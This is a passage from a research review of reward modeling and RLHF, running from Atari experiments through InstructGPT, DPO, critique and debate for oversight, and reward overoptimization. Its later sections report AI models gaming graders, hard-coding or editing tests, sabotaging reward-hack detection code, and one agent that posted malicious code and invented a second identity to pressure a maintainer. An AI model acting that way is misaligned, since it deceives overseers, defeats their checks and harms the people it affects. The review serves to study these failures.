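| Off-policy feedback | People judge behavior the agent has not tried | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Existing data | The reward model also learns from video and prose | Amount |
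| Hierarchical feedback | People judge fine details and overall quality separately | Amount |
| Natural language | People give goals and feedback in words | Amount, distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The agent predicts results before it acts | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Side-constraints | A learned filter blocks some actions outright | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | Other agents search for weaknesses | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes, gap |
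| Uncertainty estimates | The reward model indicates how unsure it is | Amount, distribution, gap |
| Inductive bias | The network's design favors sensible generalization | Amount, distribution, gap |

The agenda presents its proposals as directions to explore, in varying detail. On the use of existing data, Leike and colleagues estimate that annotating every film over 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million. They prefer blocking a dangerous action to penalizing it, because a large enough reward later could make up for the penalty. To help users trust a finished agent, they suggest splitting it in two, so that one part writes a readable plan and the other carries it out once the user has approved it.

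Leike and colleagues give the reward-result gap the least attention. They mostly attribute it to ordinary training problems, such as sparse rewards or bad settings, though they also mention inputs crafted by an adversary. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, includes recursive reward modeling and notes that much earlier work had neglected *inner alignment*, or whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on.

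### Asking about behavior before it happens

A person watching an agent can object to a disaster only after it has happened. Off-policy feedback would avoid this by showing her imagined scenarios. Leike and colleagues doubted that generated videos of unfamiliar situations would be good enough to judge, and thought describing them in words might be more feasible.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried generating the scenarios anyway. Their method, ReQueST, came from Berkeley and DeepMind. It uses a model of the environment, usually learned from random exploration, to produce four kinds of imagined behavior:

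- behavior on which several reward models disagree
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the reward model recognizes danger
- behavior unlike anything the user has labeled

The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model trains on these labels. An agent then plans its actions using the learned reward.

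In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap, starting far from the trap during training and close to it during testing. With rival methods, the user labeled only situations the agent actually reached. These methods didn't learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. ReQueST also let the user catch an error before any agent acted on it. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the reward model predicted a higher reward for going even further. The imagined behavior with the highest predicted reward overshot the goal, and the user marked it as neutral.

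The test strongly favored ReQueST. The researchers had written the model of this environment by hand, and the method could query users about any point on the map, including ones the agent couldn't have reached in a single move. When training and test started from the same place, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. A car-racing game provides better evidence, because ReQueST outperformed the other methods there with a model learned from images and no change between training and test. Querying users about situations with the lowest predicted rewards helped most in this game, because the car otherwise seldom left the road. However, all the users were programs, and random exploration could be dangerous outside a simulation.

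Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used real people for both steps. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a 3D arena while trying to stay out of danger, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then spent only ten more hours giving feedback, drawing a curve for each short clip of imagined behavior to show how well things were going at each moment.

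The agent's task was to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of the arena. The agent trained with ReQueST ate two on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors during the recordings.

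The reward was only partly learned. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the agent could have gotten the most reward by standing next to one forever. The researchers added a hand-written rule that gave a bonus when a nearby apple suddenly disappeared.

An experiment in another arena tested whether agents would tamper with their reward. The distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely learned to eat apples. The ReQueST agent took its reward from the learned model, and the contractors had marked going near the blocks as bad. It was the only agent that could do the task.

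This depends on people recognizing tampering when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognize. They suggest recursive reward modeling, in which agents help people judge behavior, as one possible remedy, but none of these experiments tested it. The method also works less well when danger comes without warning, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor lets go.

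### Alternatives to reward models

Leike and colleagues considered reward modeling the most promising direction but wanted others to pursue the alternatives too. One alternative is to train an agent to imitate people, but this requires demonstrations from experts, doesn't give the agent access to the thinking behind them, and will seldom produce an agent much better than the people it copies. Leike and colleagues still thought that imitators might be useful as research assistants.

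"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" treats inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a form of reward modeling in which the feedback is behavior. It repeats the objections that many reward functions fit the same behavior and that doing a task is an inefficient way to communicate what one wants. Assistance games let the user teach the agent but, according to the paper, rely on an unrealistic model of the user.

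In *debate*, two copies of an agent argue about a question and a person picks the winner. This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Leike and colleagues didn't know whether that is true when facts are hard to check, or whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception.

### One user, who may judge badly

The agenda covers one agent and one user. It leaves out the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's wishes, and when an agent should disobey. In a talk, Leike (2019) called these questions important but again set them aside. The agenda also includes a warning that it is a research direction and not "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment."

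Dai argued that even the single-user case was harder than this suggested, because people judge well only in a narrow range of situations. A very capable agent might change a person's surroundings so quickly that her judgment stopped being reliable. In the discussion under Vika's post, Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the agenda, which focused on what he saw as the hardest technical part of alignment.

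Dai didn't think the two problems could be separated. He imagined a user that is an AI and has sensible preferences in familiar situations, but elsewhere gives a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses. An agent that optimized for those guesses would be aligned with its user under a naive definition, but many people would find the result unacceptable. He suggested presenting the agenda as practice on an easier problem, in which the user is assumed to be safe, so that nobody would conclude alignment is easier than it is.

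## How did reward models pass from games to language models?

Christiano set out to move from games to language soon after the first experiments worked. His 2023 retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes a language prototype from mid-2017 that didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time and started a larger team to work on the problem in 2018. The team published its first results in September 2019.

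A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy and each token is an action. People judge the finished response, much as they had judged clips of Atari games.

### Comparing pieces of text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The model had already learned to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages, a stage called *pretraining*. GPT-2 could therefore already write, and people only had to steer it, whereas the Atari agents of 2017 had started out acting at random.

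The model wrote four responses to the same text, and a person picked the best. The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, which gave the whole response a single number. If $r(x, y_i)$ is the number for response $y_i$ to text $x$, the predicted probability that the person picks response $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

This is the noisily rational formula with four options instead of the two used in the 2017 work. PPO then trained the language model to write responses with high predicted rewards.

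Training the model to continue book excerpts in a particular style took only 5,000 comparisons. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% of the time for vivid description. For positive text, they also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained on scores from a product-review classifier.

After 60,000 labels, the labelers preferred the model's summaries to human ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

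The labelers had instructions to penalize mistakes but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some may also have checked for copying because it was quick. They taught the model a different goal from the one the researchers intended, as did the Atari contractors who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same option out of four about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler did so only 46% of the time.

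Poor labeling was hard to catch in time because labels arrived throughout training, as they had in Atari, and the reward model might already have learned from bad labels before the researchers noticed them. The system was also difficult to build and debug. Continuous labeling did help with summaries. People preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time to those of a model whose labels had all been collected at the start. Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended a compromise in which researchers would collect a large batch of labels, train the language model against a frozen reward model, and then collect the next batch on the new model's output.

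### The penalty for drifting

In Atari, frozen reward models had misled new agents that behaved in ways nobody had judged. A language model is less likely to do this if it stays close to its starting point, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the learned reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes response $y$, and $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model would write it. The penalty is zero if the two are equal and about $2.3\beta$ if training has made the response ten times as likely. On average, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models, which Hong and colleagues also used to measure errors in models of people.

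The penalty also keeps the model from giving the same high-scoring response every time. In the style tasks, where the labelers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

The best possible policy under this reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational formula again, weighted by how often the original model would have written each response. The $\beta$ here works in the opposite direction from the one that measures a person's rationality, since a larger value makes the model respond less to differences in reward.

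Suppose the original model writes a vague summary 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time, and the clear one scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the clear summary 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 86% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always does.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from *Sequence Tutor* (2016), not from the work on games and robots. In that paper, Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it to keep sequence-generating models close to what they had learned from data while training them to increase a reward.

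### From summaries to instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to batches and returned to pairs. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained the reward model with the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the gap in reward into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry loss of 2017 without the allowances for ties and random answers.

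They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The language models first learned to imitate summaries that people had written. After training with feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate beat them 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but a larger model trained with feedback still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

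In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the drift penalty. People liked the summaries more when the model moved slightly from its starting point. When it moved further, the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted that people would like them, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. The penalty therefore delays the failure seen in Atari, and researchers still have to choose its strength.

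Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its models. They trained their InstructGPT models in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from every pair in a ranking, which means 36 pairs for a ranking of nine.
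3. PPO trained the model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with no further labels.

The full objective in the third step is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first average is over prompts and the model's own responses, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model from step 1. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because training on feedback had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation.

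Contractors preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of its labelers and researchers rather than to human values in general. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT's responses about as much as those who had, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned the preferences of the contractors who trained it.

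*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent whose reward came from two models. One learned from people's choices between responses, and the other predicted whether a conversation broke any of 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice. To collect examples, the researchers gave each participant a rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it.

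Training on preferences alone made Sparrow more popular but also more likely to break the rules, so the second reward model was useful. When participants tried to make the finished agent break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Training didn't reduce violations of several rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect participants' well-being.

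| System | Starting point | What people judged | When labels arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and robots, 2017 | An untrained network | Two clips of one to two seconds | Throughout training |
| GPT-2, 2019 | A pretrained model | Four passages or summaries | Throughout training, or all at the start |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | A pretrained model that had imitated human summaries | Two summaries | In large batches |
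| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3 after imitating contractors | Four to nine responses | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
| Sparrow, 2022 | A pretrained model that had imitated well-rated dialogue | Several responses, and rule-breaking in whole conversations | In repeated rounds |

All four language projects kept the core of the 2017 method, reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to people's choices. The task became simpler in that InstructGPT was given one prompt, wrote one response and received one score, whereas an Atari agent's earlier moves affect its situation for thousands of steps.

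### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The formula for the best policy gives the policy that goes with any reward. Rearranged, it gives the reward that goes with any policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

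where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so it cancels out. This leaves the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much more likely training has made response $y$.

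This is the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward model's numbers.

In the earlier example of two summaries, training with $\beta = 1$ raised the probability of the clear summary from 10% to 45%, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.5. The vague summary fell from 90% to 55%, which gives about −0.5. The gap is 2, which equals the difference in reward that produced those probabilities. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works in the opposite direction, adjusting the probabilities until the reward gaps they imply match people's choices. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly affect the adjustment most.

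GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above the human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had about 6 billion parameters.

DPO is still reward inference, since it relies on the same model of how people choose. However, it gives up the separation between goal and behavior that DeepMind wanted in its 2018 agenda. Both are now in one network, so nobody can check the goal before training the model to pursue it. In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so people don't judge anything new that the model starts doing. Rafailov and colleagues left open how badly DPO over-optimizes, but thought a slight late decline in one of their experiments might be an example.

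### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an October 2026 tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, still presents demonstrations, followed by a reward model and then reinforcement learning, as the standard sequence, though it also covers DPO. A tutorial is better evidence of what researchers teach than of what companies do, and companies report using a wider mixture of rewards.

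One addition is the *verifiable reward*, which comes from an automatic check, such as running a unit test or comparing a response with a known answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, largely on such checks. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, but used them for general requests that no simple program can grade. Alibaba's May 2025 report on its Qwen3 models describes a similar division. Rules graded some tasks, a language model compared other responses with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored responses to tasks without one.

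AI judges and written rubrics now do some of the remaining work. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier research in which people wrote a rubric and a language model produced the comparisons. In their own summary study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, compared its own responses against rubrics during training.

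In these systems, reward models fitted to human comparisons mainly cover qualities that are hard to check, such as helpfulness and tone. All three are open-weight models from 2025, and the leading closed models of late 2026 may combine learned and verifiable rewards differently. Verifiable rewards also partly bring back the situation before reward inference, because a unit test is a proxy reward that can leave things out, just as Alice's instructions left out the vase.

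### How much did the simulated work contribute?

Several of the same people worked on both games and language models. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on the 2017 experiments and co-wrote the first two language papers, and Christiano also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Jan Leike, the first author of DeepMind's 2018 agenda, was one of InstructGPT's two team leads. Irving worked on the 2018 Atari experiments, then on GPT-2, and then on Sparrow after moving to DeepMind.

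Ziegler and colleagues say they follow the 2017 work in asking people to pick the best option. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to work on simulated robots and Atari games, and take their aim of training models to act on users' intentions from the 2018 agenda.

But much of the method had other sources. Besides the drift penalty, Stiennon and colleagues credit *learning to rank*, which others had used to order search results, for their approach to reward modeling. Machine translation researchers were also training systems on human judgments before OpenAI published its first work on human feedback for language. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve translations on eBay. Users' five-star ratings were too unreliable to help, but evidence from how people used the site's search did.

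A month later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected more careful judgments of 800 German-to-English translations. Sixteen people rated them on a five-point scale and fourteen compared them in pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to each kind of judgment and trained the translation model against it. The translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

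A group outside OpenAI and DeepMind had trained a language system against a learned model of human judgments more than a year before the GPT-2 paper. The group's work wasn't fully independent of theirs, because it followed Christiano and colleagues in fitting the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons. But ratings, which didn't need that model, worked better than comparisons.

This makes the preference for comparisons one of the likelier legacies of the experiments on simulated agents. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes others for promoting comparisons for language without evaluating how reliable they were. The criticism is a little harsh on OpenAI, whose researchers had measured how often labelers agreed. Ziegler and colleagues also had their own reason to use comparisons, since people in their early experiments had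 struggled to give consistent scores.

Christiano writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, and that he wanted to show it could work. But he believes John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he credits with building ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him.

A commenter on Christiano's retrospective disagreed, arguing that Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory focused on advancing AI that had built an RLHF system. DeepMind's Sparrow is a partial counterexample, but it wasn't an independent discovery either, because Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Christiano was also answering critics who thought RLHF had sped up dangerous AI development, so he had a reason to play down his own influence.

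The translation work is better evidence that RLHF would have arrived without the Atari experiments, although it was far smaller and its gains were modest. The simulated experiments probably brought RLHF to large language models sooner, both through the people who ran them and by providing evidence that a few thousand comparisons could be enough, but how much sooner is a guess.

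## How did the rest of the 2018 agenda fare on language models?

InstructGPT showed that reward modeling works on text that people can judge fairly quickly. Jan Leike and colleagues had also wanted to train agents whose work is too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. Leike kept pursuing this goal at OpenAI, where he co-wrote three papers that came close to trying recursive reward modeling, in which trained agents help people judge the next agent's work.

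### Summaries of summaries

The agenda's main example was an agent that writes novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried the related task of summarizing novels. Judging a summary of a whole book requires reading the book first, and collecting feedback that way would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

In Wu and colleagues' book summarization project, a program cut each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The program then joined these summaries in batches, typically of 10 to 13, for the model to summarize, and repeated this until one summary was left. Books with hundreds of thousands of words took three rounds of combining. Labelers wrote sample summaries at the various levels and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. Above the lowest level, they worked from the model's earlier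 summaries instead of the book. These earlier summaries therefore helped people judge the model's later ones, which is why Wu and colleagues consider the project a form of recursive reward modeling.

They tested it on 40 popular books from 2020. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but the model's average was well below the human average. Many of its summaries read like lists of events.

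The agenda had left open whether errors would build up from one level to the next, and here they did. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single step, because labelers checked each step only against the text the model had been given for it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model's input included too little of the chapter to make this clear, and the model summarized the request as a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up would see only that summary, not the original passage.

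Training on the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained on just the opening sections of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect one cause is that each round of training changes the summaries the lower levels produce, so the upper levels keep receiving text unlike what they were trained on.

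### Models that point out flaws

The next project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), dropped the levels and studied the help given to human evaluators. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

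Labelers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. To check whether labelers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries containing a planted flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of their critiques that were valid barely changed (71% with help and 73% without).

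These labelers listed flaws, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues moved on to computer code and trained the critic itself with RLHF. Contractors inserted bugs into code, and the trained model, CriticGPT, caught more of them than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

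CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, a second person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second labelers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged.

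McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted judgments because it would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic could also introduce consistent errors. They called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and said they didn't know whether it could support a second step.

### Critiques of critiques, and debates

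Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested higher levels of critique in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They had 32 graduates answer exam questions, judge pairs of answers, judge pairs of those judgments, and then judge pairs of the resulting judgments. The earlier material was written entirely by people in some tests and by a language model that was better at the questions than the graduates in others. The table shows the percentage of questions people got right.

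| What the person did | English exam, human material | School math, human material | Harder math, Qwen2.5-72B's material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 49.1 | 66.3 | 43.8 |
| Judged two answers | 58.1 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Judged two critiques | 60.9 | 90.6 | 70.3 |
| Judged two critiques of critiques | 67.2 | 93.8 | 65.6 |

With human material, accuracy rose at every level. Some of that gain comes from seeing more people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared each level with a majority vote that took about as much effort. On school math, a vote among seven people who answered the question was right 85.9% of the time, still below 93.8%. But on a Chinese reading test, judging critiques did no better than a vote among people who had judged answers.

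With the AI's material, accuracy fell at the third level, as it did with a smaller model on both math and English. The drops were only 2 to 5 points on small sets of questions, but they came at the stage where the recursion would have to keep working. The model alone got 63.3% of the harder math right, so people at the third level were only slightly ahead of it.

More recent experiments have tested debate, which the agenda had listed as an alternative. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about subjects such as supersonic aircraft. The whole study had 507 participants. The researchers led about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50%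 expected from guessing. When judges instead questioned a single model that argued for one answer, their accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues use this second setup to represent ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues the other side.

Results were mixed when AI models judged the debates. In one setup, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

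Fact-checking research at Google DeepMind produced the best result on realistic material. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. An AI checker with a search engine rated 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest agreement, people were more accurate than the checker (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the checker's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

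Other kinds of help worked less well. When raters also saw the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the checker too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right form of help has to keep changing.

None of these later studies trained a model on people's assisted judgments and then used that model to assist the next round of judgments. Wu and colleagues did something close to this in 2021, using GPT-3 on a task that is easy to divide into parts.

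### How reward hacking looks in text

Reward gaming, where the agent exploits mistakes in its reward model, was the main concern in the agenda, and the evidence at the time came from frozen reward models in Atari. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the same effect for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As in many of the Atari runs, a program provided the labels instead of a human. They used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

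The predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each of two ways to optimize. One is to generate $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, and the other is reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, so it measures how far optimization has moved the responses. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploiting the reward model's mistakes reduces it. Both coefficients differ between methods.

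If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for the first method, the true reward peaks at $d = 2$, or keeping the best of about 150 responses. Keeping the best of about 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 and loses a quarter of the gain, though the predicted reward continues to rise. Larger reward models delayed the decline in true reward. The drift penalty used in RLHF didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from the original model, so in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

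A gold model can itself be wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by using math questions with known answers, which they hid from the training process. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the judgments. The judge was a smaller model, Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as Flash got better at writing wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

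The researchers then added an opponent, a second copy of the model that criticized each solution before the judge decided and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

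This is also a version of the recursion. Leike and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that the agent and its helper could be copies of one model, trained together as opponents in a game. Each improvement in the solver then improves the critic as well. The judge in this experiment was an AI biased towards long answers, so in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction of this kind, hacking the judge is probably the default result of training with debate.

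### When the reward is a test

Verifiable rewards replace the learned judge with a check, such as a software test, but models can exploit the check too. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) reports that the model sometimes returned the exact values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, or changed the test. The Claude 4 card, published three months later, reports that this kind of hard-coding had fallen by about two-thirds. Exploiting a weak test is reward gaming, while editing the test is reward tampering, which Leike and colleagues had considered the more remote possibility.

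*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in unrelated tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with a code that the test system read as success. When the model was later asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Because the researchers had taught the cheats and chosen vulnerable tasks, the result shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often it happens. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of this other misbehavior.

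Christiano now presents this as a reason for alarm. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told an audience in Toronto in November he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By her account, he and Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary fix because it rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and models are learning to game the grading.

His example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had been evaluating. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the project's maintainer got in the way, it created a second identity to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable. The agent was clearly pursuing its task by means nobody wanted. But the incident happened during an evaluation, and the article gives no evidence about which part of the agent's training produced the behavior.

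### Do fresh labels help?

In Atari, collecting new labels during training kept reward hacking temporary. Researchers have since compared "online" and "offline" training for text, but there "online" often means that the model keeps generating new responses to train on, not that people keep providing new labels. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Tang, Guo and colleagues at DeepMind, found that models did better when trained on their own newest responses than on a fixed collection. The coverage and quality of the fixed data didn't fully explain the difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, reached a similar result for both math and general requests, and found that refreshing the responses occasionally worked about as well as refreshing them constantly.

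These experiments used new responses but kept the same judge. Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy fall in that setting, so new responses alone don't prevent reward hacking. The Atari result was instead about new human judgments.

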